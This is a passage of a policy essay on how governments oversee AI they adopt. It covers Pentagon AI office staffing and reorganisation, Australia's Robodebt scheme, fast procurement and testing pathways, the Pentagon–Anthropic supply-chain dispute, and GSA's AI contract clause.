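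The office's Responsible AI Division, which supports this work, was allowed to employ 10 people, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The department counted 378 uses of AI that month, or at least 126 for each member of the division, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. The department's components are responsible for reviewing each system, but three people can't give the many reviewers much help.

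The Responsible AI Working Council, a forum dating from 2021 where the components were supposed to learn from each other, also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems during those months that collaboration would have helped with. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, gives two examples. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force had difficulty getting information about other components' practices while it was building its own governance structure.

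Officials explained the AI office's lapse in oversight by telling GAO that other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks. Risk management is itself a kind of oversight, so a preference for promoting AI doesn't fully explain the lapse. It looks at least partly like the result of too few people with too many jobs.

GAO also surveyed ten components, including the Army, Cyber Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and asked each about a single use of AI. Nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. But according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, four respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. Four said their offices had identified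 no operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system's output continuously after deployment.

Ten systems are too few to represent at least 378, and GAO warns against generalizing from them. Someone may also have checked a system even if a requirement was missing. Still, the answers suggest that components found it easier to create an oversight body than to establish what it should look for in a particular system.

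Some of the components' difficulties are reasons for a stronger central authority. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force reported that its industry partners' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. A central office could build one classified version of the tools for all the services, and it could use the whole department's budget as leverage to press vendors for disclosure. The audit therefore gives little support to the idea that the Pentagon would oversee AI better if it left each service alone.

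### Moving the AI office

The Pentagon has also changed where its AI office sits in the hierarchy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the office's predecessor began in 2018 under the department's chief information officer. The CDAO replaced it under a December 2021 order and reported directly to the deputy secretary, which was supposed to give the new office more power. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering.

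Feinberg gave speed as the main reason. He said the move would "accelerate capability delivery" by unifying AI strategy, development and implementation under one official, and would streamline management and oversight without changing the office's legal duties. Supporters called it the next step toward a uniform push for AI across the department. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the CDAO's predecessor, thought it would have the opposite effect, because moving an office away from the top signals to the armed forces that its work isn't a priority. The experience of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, gives his view some support. Senior officials reportedly said the unit lost influence when it reported to the same under secretary, and Congress later required its director to report directly to the secretary.

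Both sides were arguing mostly about adoption, but the move also affected oversight. It centralized authority by putting research, engineering and deployment under one official, but it also weakened central control by giving the AI office less standing with the armed services. An official who reports to the deputy secretary can ask for a decision that binds the Army, while an official one level down has to persuade the under secretary first. An overseer may need that standing more than an adopter does, because the services have their own reasons to adopt AI and fewer reasons to accept an order to stop.

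The dates in GAO's audit limit how much anyone can blame on the move. The council had stopped meeting months earlier, and it resumed in the month of the move. The survey of ten components ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, the day Feinberg signed the memo. Staffing is the clearest link. AI office officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while the office was restructuring. However, a count from February 2026 can't show how many of the seven posts were empty before the move.

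GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter that sets out its role and how often it meets, and that the CDAO address the division's need for staff. The department agreed with both recommendations, but GAO still lists them as open and has set no date for completing them. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. Given that history, the department's agreement is weak evidence that the division will get the staff it needs.

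In November 2026 the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, after the Trump administration's new term for AI. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the announcement says the office is responsible for giving the technology to warfighters "at speed and scale". The office then removed most of its leaders from its website, which now lists only its head and the principal deputy. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were vacant.

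People inside the department may well know who is in charge of Maven, but a congressional committee or a vendor that finds a fault in it also needs to know whom to tell. Central control makes this more important because fewer other people have the authority to act.

### One official with two jobs

The head of the Pentagon's AI office is responsible both for getting the department to adopt AI and for overseeing whether it does so responsibly. Officials from the office told GAO that even its Responsible AI Division was meant to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also easing policy and regulatory barriers.

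Adopting AI and overseeing it are compatible while tests go well, because a good result gives people a reason to use the system. The two jobs conflict when a tester finds a fault shortly before a deadline. If the tester and the project manager report to different people, the disagreement has to go to someone above them both, who hears each side. An official who supervises both can settle it privately, and may have promised the system to a superior. A separate testing office can still object from outside, though the Pentagon has cut its own.

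There are good arguments for putting one official in charge of both adopting and overseeing AI. That official can pause a deployment to fix a problem without negotiating with another office, and can't blame another office when something goes wrong. An overseer who helps plan a system also learns about its faults earlier than one who first sees it at the final review. But all of these advantages depend on the official wanting to use the power to stop a deployment.

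Homeland Security has centralized more authority in its chief AI officer. ExecutiveGov reports that under the department's 2025 AI directive, the officer led governance and oversight and set the priorities for deploying AI. A revised directive took effect in September 2026, and the department quietly released it in October. Wilkinson reports that it lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including outright prohibitions such as the ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board has a comparable power to waive internal rules that slow down AI.

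A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Bowman objects that a waiver can last indefinitely, and that the chief AI officer can grant one without telling lawmakers or the public and without a separate check by the department's privacy and civil rights staff. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told Wilkinson that any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that explained away a conflict with other policies.

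Wilkinson's article gives no explanation from the department for the new power. ICE did comment on its own use of AI, because it had just awarded a $125 million contract for services that would make it possible to monitor a million people. A spokesperson said ICE's use of AI is subject to the applicable governance requirements and its information office would assess whether the contractor's use is consistent with the directive. This leaves the critics' question open, since a system that a rule prohibits could still be consistent with the directive if the chief AI officer had waived that rule.

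Some power to make exceptions is reasonable. After a hurricane, for example, the department might want to use an image-recognition tool to find damaged houses before finishing the usual paperwork. A 30-day waiver that required the privacy office's consent would cover that case. The new directive also narrows the chief privacy officer's role, from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it complies with them. Together the changes leave more to the judgment of one person, who is also responsible for getting AI into use. Wilkinson reports no case in which that person has used the power to make exceptions, so its practical effect is still unknown.

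### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a civilian example of what happens when the people in charge of a system can overrule or ignore those who find it faulty. The scheme used no machine learning, and its central calculation was a division that a clerk could have done by hand, so nobody could blame an opaque model for what went wrong.

The scheme looked for people who had received too much in welfare benefits. Claimants reported their income every two weeks, and each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office knew only how much each person had earned over a longer period, often a full year. The scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the two didn't match, it asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If the person didn't reply or couldn't produce old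 payslips, it used the average to calculate a debt.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with a steady income but can be badly wrong for everyone else. For example, a simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income and owing nothing. But averaging spreads the A$26,000 in wages over all 26 fortnights, and the resulting A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce every payment by A$450. The scheme would calculate a debt of A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights.

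Before the scheme began in 2015, staff sometimes used averages, but they usually investigated a case before raising a debt, for example by contacting the employer. From 2016, an online system handled most of the work, and claimants had to prove that they owed nothing. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. An agency that wanted to adopt automation quickly could have seen this increase as a success.

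The idea came from officials in the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, and it promised large budget savings. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, took it to Cabinet in 2015. A different department, Social Services, was responsible for the law on benefits. In late 2014 its lawyers had advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with that law, and its policy staff had also objected. An early briefing to Morrison said the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that reached Cabinet said it would not.

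More warnings followed once the scheme was running. In 2017 a compliance officer wrote to the head of Human Services to explain why the debts were wrong. That year Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average alone could not establish a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the department did not appeal or change its method. In 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its solicitor-general concluded that the debts had no legal basis.

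The royal commission that investigated the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. It also found that the two departments had misled the national ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. Its 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions across the government.

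The government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million of that. It agreed to refund what it had collected and drop the rest. A class action added A$112 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in 2021. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a second claim, which would bring refunds and compensation to more than A$1.3 billion.

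Centralization explains some of this. One decision applied a faulty method to the whole country, and local staff who saw the errors had no power to stop it. The same central control later let the government end averaging and identify hundreds of thousands of debts to refund. That would have been harder if each regional office had used its own method and kept its own records.

But the legal expertise sat in a separate department from the scheme, and that department's lawyers gave the right warning before the scheme began. They had no authority to make anyone follow their advice, and their superiors did not insist on it. In 2017 the head of Human Services became the head of Social Services, so the official who had run the scheme now led the department that was supposed to know whether it was lawful. A separate overseer is therefore not enough if it can't publish its findings or block a decision.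 The tribunal came closer to effective oversight because it could cancel individual debts, but each cancellation helped only one claimant.

### Central coordination with overseers in every department

A different approach is to keep standards and coordination at the center while giving more of the oversight to the people who use the AI. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, argue for this approach for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks and use other software to do so. They interviewed six German officials from six agencies, three federal, two state and one municipal.

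The officials described oversight that was specialized but not centralized. Separate units or individuals handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could often veto a project. Project teams consulted them at set points, such as when a project started or added a new kind of data. Oversight mostly stopped after approval. Relations between project teams and compliance staff were often adversarial, and some teams narrowed their projects before compliance staff saw them. Only one official knew of a body in their own organization with formal authority over AI specifically.

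Overseers in the German agencies were clearly independent and had strong vetoes when a system came up for approval, but they had little contact with it afterward, so oversight was not continuous. Robodebt had a different problem, because its overseers had too little power over the project.

Agents make this arrangement harder to sustain. An agent that answers citizens' questions may draw on the customer service department's procedures, the IT department's software and a third department's data, so it may be unclear who is responsible for a fault. It also acts too often for staff to ask a separate unit about each action. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments that use agents must do much of the daily oversight themselves. They would keep some central oversight, partly because relying on a tool may affect how workers judge it. Specialized units could still test agents before deployment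 and audit them occasionally.

Officials who had worked in mixed teams, where compliance experts helped run the project, reported smoother oversight and more successful projects. If this holds more widely, central coordination could both speed up adoption and improve oversight. But the evidence is thin. All six officials had taken an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, and they were describing how their agencies governed digital projects in general, so the conclusions about agents come from combining their accounts with published research. People who enjoyed working in a mixed team may also overrate how well it caught errors, and a compliance expert who has helped run a project for a year may find it harder to veto.

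The proposal also assumes that departments have people to do the work. The interviewees reported that staff outside the digital units had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw overseeing imperfect tools as another burden. The Pentagon already divides the work roughly as Schmitz and colleagues recommend, with standards at the center and execution in the components. But its council stopped meeting for months and most of its central posts stayed empty, so the components were responsible for execution with little coordination from the center.

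## Fast procurement

Much of the AI that government bodies use comes from vendors, so what their staff can check depends partly on what the contract lets them see and change. Fast procurement can mean signing a contract quickly or getting improved versions of the product quickly after signing. People call both agility, but signing quickly leaves less time to agree on tests and data, while quick updates shorten the time that a known fault stays in use.

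### Five ways for the Pentagon to buy

In January 2020 the Pentagon reorganized its buying rules into "pathways", each with its own reviews and paperwork. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) examines the four pathways relevant to weapons testing. It covers the rules as they stood before Hegseth ordered another overhaul in November 2025.

Major capability acquisition is the traditional route for large systems such as ships and aircraft. A program compares its options, matures the technology, develops the system, builds a small first batch and then moves to full production. Senior officials must approve its progress at three milestones. Contractors and the government test the design during development. Government testers then conduct operational testing, in which they try the first batch in realistic conditions. For the largest programs, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must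 by law approve the plans for this testing. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability.

The middle tier is for technology mature enough to prototype or field within five years. A rapid prototyping program builds a working model and demonstrates it in operational conditions. A rapid fielding program starts with a proven design and is supposed to begin production within six months.

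On the software pathway, program staff write a short statement of what users need and sign an agreement with users about how they will take part. Engineers build a minimum viable product, the simplest version worth using, and improve it as users try it. The first operational release is due within a year of funding, and further releases are due at least once a year.

Urgent capability acquisition aims to deliver within two years what commanders need for a current or expected conflict. Testers do a shortened assessment and report the faults they find, but a fault doesn't automatically block fielding. Officials later decide whether to drop the system, keep it or turn it into a regular program.

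Programs on different pathways can use an other transaction agreement (OTA), a deal exempt from most federal contracting rules. The two sides therefore negotiate terms that would otherwise be standard. If the government chose the vendor competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can move to production without another competition. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed OTAs worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

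| Route | What it skips | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Major capability acquisition | None of the standard steps | Milestone reviews, developmental tests, operational tests before full production |
| Middle tier | Milestone reviews and the traditional approval of requirements | A test strategy and a demonstration in operational conditions, though the independent test office covers few of these programs |
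| Software pathway | Milestone reviews and the traditional approval of requirements | User agreements, repeated testing, cybersecurity tests |
| Urgent capability acquisition | Most early analysis and full operational testing before fielding | A shortened assessment, user feedback, a later decision on the system's future |
| Other transaction agreement | Most federal contracting rules, including standard terms on data rights and accounting | The terms that the negotiators write, plus any tests that the program's pathway requires |

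Faster procurement doesn't always mean less testing. A software acquisition program that tests every release may learn more about its product in a year than an aircraft program learns in five. But the value of that testing depends largely on who does it and whether anyone has to act on the results.

### Accidents and slow development

In *Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the history of military accidents to argue for shorter development cycles. He traces several accidents partly to software that the armed forces developed slowly and with little feedback from users. If sailors or soldiers don't use a system in earnest until its design is finished, their complaints come when changes are most expensive.

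One case is the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655. On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacking fighter might. The large displays in the command center did not show altitude, so sailors had to compare successive readings on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number, and some later analyses suggest that the captain asked about the old one, which by then belonged to a different aircraft.

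Users could have pointed out these faults. A few realistic exercises with a busy crew might have shown that people misread altitude under pressure, and the Navy's investigators recommended a better way of displaying it. But the case is weaker evidence that slow development was to blame. Wayne Meyer, the admiral who ran the Aegis program, was known for the motto "build a little, test a little, learn a lot", which is close to what advocates of agile development recommend today. The investigators mostly blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, so better judgment might have prevented the shootdown even with poor displays.

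Ding's other example is the Patriot air defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the classification criteria covered anti-radar missiles worldwide and had not been adjusted for those Iraq was known to have. The system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticized how automatically Patriot operated and how much its crews had learned to trust the software.

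A military that updated its software often could have narrowed those criteria before the invasion. But John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent many years studying Patriot crews, has written that operational tests revealed the misclassification problem before the war and that the Army didn't fix it. Shorter development cycles make repairs easier, but if he is right, the Army already had the feedback it needed and lacked someone with the authority and the will to insist on a repair.

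An earlier Patriot failure is better evidence for speed. In the 1991 Gulf War, a small error in the system's timekeeping grew the longer a battery ran. After about 100 hours, the clock was off by a third of a second, which shifted the radar's search area for an incoming missile by almost 700 meters. Israeli users reported a loss of accuracy on February 11. On February 25, the battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. Users had already found the fault and engineers had fixed it, so faster delivery alone could have saved lives. Clear instructions to restart the system every few hours could also have saved them.

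All three cases support the claim that user feedback matters, but only Dhahran shows that a quicker update would probably have changed the outcome. The cases can't show how much slow development adds to the risk of an accident, because Ding's method starts from accidents and leaves out the many slowly developed systems that never had one. As Kane and Chaudhry point out, generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so an update that fixes one behavior may change others that testers had already approved. The Patriot clock repair carried little of this risk.

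### Testing rules on the fast and slow routes

GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices of companies that develop products quickly. These companies involve testers when they plan a product, test it in repeated rounds, ask users for feedback throughout, and use digital twins, which are virtual copies that engineers update to match the real product. The policies for the software and urgent pathways reflected more of these practices than the policies for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most of the spending on weapons.

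Outside cybersecurity, only software programs have to plan for repeated rounds of testing. They also have to sign agreements with their users, and the testing rules for urgent programs call for user feedback to improve the design. The policy on developmental testing brings testers into planning on the middle tier and software pathways, but not on the other two. None of the policies guaranteed testers access to a contractor's digital twin.

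This supports only the claim that a fast route can have good testing on paper. GAO reviewed the acquisition and test documents of eight weapons programs and found no evidence that the programs had put the four practices into effect. Officials from nearly half the programs said they had not asked testers for input on their acquisition strategies. GAO also did not count the faults that testers caught on each route, so its review can't establish whether software programs field safer systems. The practices come from companies that want to develop products quickly. They make testing more useful to developers, but testers who are involved early may still have no power to stop a bad product.

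The review helps explain why testing has a reputation for slowing programs down. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from the contractor sometimes took an extra year of negotiation because officials had not settled access in the contract. Navy testers said that many program managers put off testing while they dealt with other problems, and that the system gave them no incentive to involve testers early. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers traditionally didn't share their findings until the final report was signed, so engineers kept working without the results.

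The Pentagon and the Navy objected that GAO was unfairly blaming testing for delays. GAO replied that it did not intend to, and that the delays had several causes, including technical problems that programs discovered late. Dropping a late test would save time but leave the problems in the system for soldiers to find.

Hegseth's November 2025 overhaul could strengthen or weaken oversight. GAO noted that his memorandum reflects several practices GAO recommends, such as adapting tests to the system. But the memorandum also calls for less oversight of testing, and it followed deep cuts to the office that does much of that oversight. The Pentagon could follow GAO's advice about speed without keeping testers who are free to report problems.

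### Contracts that leave out the tests

GAO's review of AI acquisitions shows what can happen when an agency signs a contract before it decides how to check what it is buying. GAO studied 13 purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at GSA, and read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing the damage from natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long to meet FEMA's deadlines, so the agency used an existing one. That limited the terms it could add, and officials told GAO that they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award, which left FEMA with one less way to find out whether the tool worked.

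In another purchase, FEMA used AI to assess damaged buildings from aerial images. It awarded the contract without the necessary data rights, so it couldn't share the model's output with state and other federal agencies. This was mainly a problem for disaster relief, but it also meant that state officials couldn't check the output, and they might have recognized mistakes about their own towns. FEMA's staff had noticed that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwellings. They told the vendor but kept no record of the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere. By February 2026 FEMA had retired both tools, and GAO does not say why.

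The early contracts for Project Maven also lacked requirements for holding vendors accountable, because the Pentagon had put speed first. Officials added performance requirements to later contracts, and they gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. A hasty first contract does less damage if it is small and short, since the agency can soon write a better one.

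An agency can acquire AI that it never asked for. The GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot for which there was no defined requirement. This is a very fast way to adopt AI, but without a requirement, the agency has no agreed standard to test the chatbot against.

Slow procurement also causes problems for oversight. VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. By then, its testing terms may describe a product the vendor has replaced. The extra time also doesn't give an agency the people it needs. Officials working on a VA tool for benefits claims said they struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts. They also said the department's standard contract language for AI was out of date.

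GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety and warns that they do not represent all federal AI. It relied heavily on what officials remembered and were willing to report, and it did not measure whether fast purchases turned out worse than slow ones. The small sample matters less for the FEMA officials' account, because they described a direct tradeoff in which meeting the deadline meant giving up the right to require tests.

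OTAs let an agency negotiate any test terms it likes, and they attract companies that would refuse a standard government contract. This freedom helps oversight only if the government's negotiators know what to ask for. GAO found in earlier work that OTAs risk reducing accountability and transparency compared with ordinary contracts. It can be hard for outsiders to find out what the military has agreed with AI companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

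### Relying on the vendor's own tests

If an agency signs a contract before running its own tests, it must rely mostly on the vendor's results. These may be accurate but still misleading, because a system's performance depends on which cases are tested.

Suppose a vendor's model correctly identifies 95 percent of damaged houses and 95 percent of undamaged ones. Half the houses in the vendor's test are damaged, so 95 percent of the houses the model flags are damaged. The agency then uses the model on 10,000 houses after a storm that damaged only 200. The model flags 190 of the damaged houses, but also 490 of the 9,800 undamaged ones. Only 28 percent of its flags are correct, even though its error rates are the same as in the vendor's test. An inspector who relied on the vendor's test would trust the flags too much.

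The model may also do worse in a new place. FEMA officials expected their model to make errors on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They could not have worked out from a published score how large the errors would be in a particular Louisiana county, for example.

The White House budget office's 2025 guidance on buying AI says agencies should test AI before awarding a contract and be able to keep evaluating it afterward. For independent evaluations, they should use data that resembles what the system will handle in use and that the vendor can't see, because a vendor that has seen the test data can tune its model to it, even without meaning to cheat. But GAO lists testing before award as a step the guidance encourages, not one it requires.

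Testing also takes skill and money. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no universal AI tests exist because the systems vary so much. A small agency may reasonably use vendors' scores to narrow a list of ten products to two, then spend its limited time testing those two on its own cases. The GSA does similar testing for the whole government through USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. It runs its own tests on the models before signing multiyear contracts, and on new versions to see whether they are worth their higher prices. Agencies that use the platform can get a model quickly without relying on the vendor's claims about how well it works.

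### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract can also limit how the buyer uses the product. This gives the vendor a role in oversight from outside the government, since a company that doesn't answer to the military can refuse to let it use a model in certain ways. A 2026 dispute tested how effective such limits are.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that the company loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the government from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive,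 Dario Amodei, three days to accept a similar term. According to ASIS's *Legal Report*, Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force it to remove its safeguards.

Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before applied such a designation to an American company. Anthropic's complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, says the GSA also ended a contract that had made Claude available to all three branches of the federal government.

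The Pentagon wanted access to the models for all lawful purposes. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) summarizes its central argument, which is that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. President Trump also accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a company's management. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether a tool will be available.

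Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In court it argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's authority and was unconstitutional. The Pentagon could have declined to buy Claude on those terms, as any customer can. The designation went further by restricting defense contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work.

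The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful and called it "retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk that the law covers.

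By then the Pentagon was already replacing the models. Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the department was about to finish doing so for its classified work. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20, when the request was apparently still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear the case.

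Vendor limits have some strengths as oversight. The vendor knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and it can refuse a use whether or not an agency has filled its oversight posts. But the limits only restrict kinds of use, so they don't help anyone find wrong answers in uses that the contract allows. The vendor can loosen the limits at any time, and a big contract gives it a reason to. It also may not know whether the military is keeping to them unless it has access to classified records.

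Fast procurement weakens this form of oversight further. On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Having more vendors keeps the Pentagon from depending on a single company, but it also makes it easier to drop a company that refuses a request, as well as a model that performs badly. Kane and Chaudhry note that the department did not add staff, infrastructure or legal capacity for evaluation to match. Under an "any lawful use" term, the law and the department's own overseers determine which uses are acceptable, so the case for the term depends on how well those overseers can do their job.

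### A standard contract clause

The GSA's new AI clause tries to write the government's oversight rights into contracts from the start. According to Will, the clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a large language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors. The government can also suspend the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed performance problems. Vendors have seven days to report a material change that makes the model's output materially more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance.

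The reporting duty matters because a vendor can change a model after the government has tested it. Without notice, an agency might keep relying on test results for a version it no longer uses. In seven days, a busy office can still make thousands of decisions with the changed model, and the vendor is the first to judge whether a change is material.

GSA's AI contract clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), vendors must also report material violations within 72 hours and supply documentation when compliance depends on how an agency sets up the model. The clause generally takes precedence over a vendor's own policies and terms of service where they conflict. It therefore gives the government more power to oversee vendors,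 but may also make it harder for them to restrict how the government uses their models.

The first draft of GSA's clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have applied to AI capabilities in general, but the final version covers only products in which a large language model is a material feature. If FEMA bought its two tools today, the clause would probably cover the one that helped write disaster plans but not the one that assessed damage from aerial images, although a wrong assessment could also affect people who need help.

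*'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports mixed views of the clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls it a significant improvement on the earlier drafts. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", which nobody has clearly defined. Officials could use it to punish a vendor for answers they dislike. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, says parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

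Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that an October memo to the Pentagon's acquisition leaders supports Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A test for political slant is a kind of oversight, but it doesn't show a commander whether a model can distinguish a truck from a missile launcher.

Officials at all the agencies GAO studied said vetted contract terms would help them. But a contractual right to test is of little use to an agency that has nobody to run the tests.

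### Fast updates and fast signatures

The evidence supports updating tools quickly, with testers involved, more than it supports signing contracts quickly. Suppose a fault in a claims tool causes 300 wrong rejections a week. If the agency gets a corrected version two weeks after someone finds the fault, the tool wrongly rejects another 600 claims in the meantime. If the agency has to wait a year for the next release, it wrongly rejects another 15,600. Signing the original contract two weeks sooner has no comparable benefit for oversight.

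Updates can also come too fast for testers. If a vendor releases a new version every four weeks and testing takes six, every test report describes a version that the vendor has already replaced. The agency could skip some releases, automate repeated tests, or get new versions before they go into use. Automation and early access usually require the vendor's cooperation, which is easiest to get before the agency signs the contract. Otherwise the agency may have to negotiate for access afterward, perhaps while already using the system. Air Force testers spent up to a year negotiating for access.

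Signing a contract quickly does the least harm when the contract is small, ends soon and gives the agency the right to test the product. A large contract without that right commits the agency to a product it may be unable to check, and the agency loses bargaining power once its staff depend on the product. Urgency sometimes justifies the risk, for example when troops are under attack and have no other defense, but an administrative deadline is a much weaker reason to take it.

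Federal policy sets a firm deadline for adopting frontier models but not for checking them. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeats the Pentagon's one-month deadline for new models. It also makes assurance, the work of establishing that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but it doesn't name an office to do that work or fund it.

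## Tolerance for risk

Officials who ask for more tolerance of risk can mean three different things. They may be willing to run experiments that could fail, as when a benefits agency tries a claims tool on 500 closed cases whose right answers it already knows, accepting that the tool may prove useless and the trial a waste of money. They may be willing to field a system whose failures are unknown, as when the agency uses the tool on live claims before it knows how often the tool fails or in what way. Or they may be willing to let other people bear the harm, as when the agency doesn't mind the failures much because claimants will suffer from them while it keeps the savings.

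Tolerance for any of these kinds of risk speeds up adoption, but an agency may tolerate one kind and not another. A nervous agency may refuse to test an AI tool on closed cases because a failed trial is embarrassing, then buy the same tool for live claims because few managers lose their jobs for buying what every other agency has bought. This exposes claimants to a larger risk than the one the agency avoided for itself.

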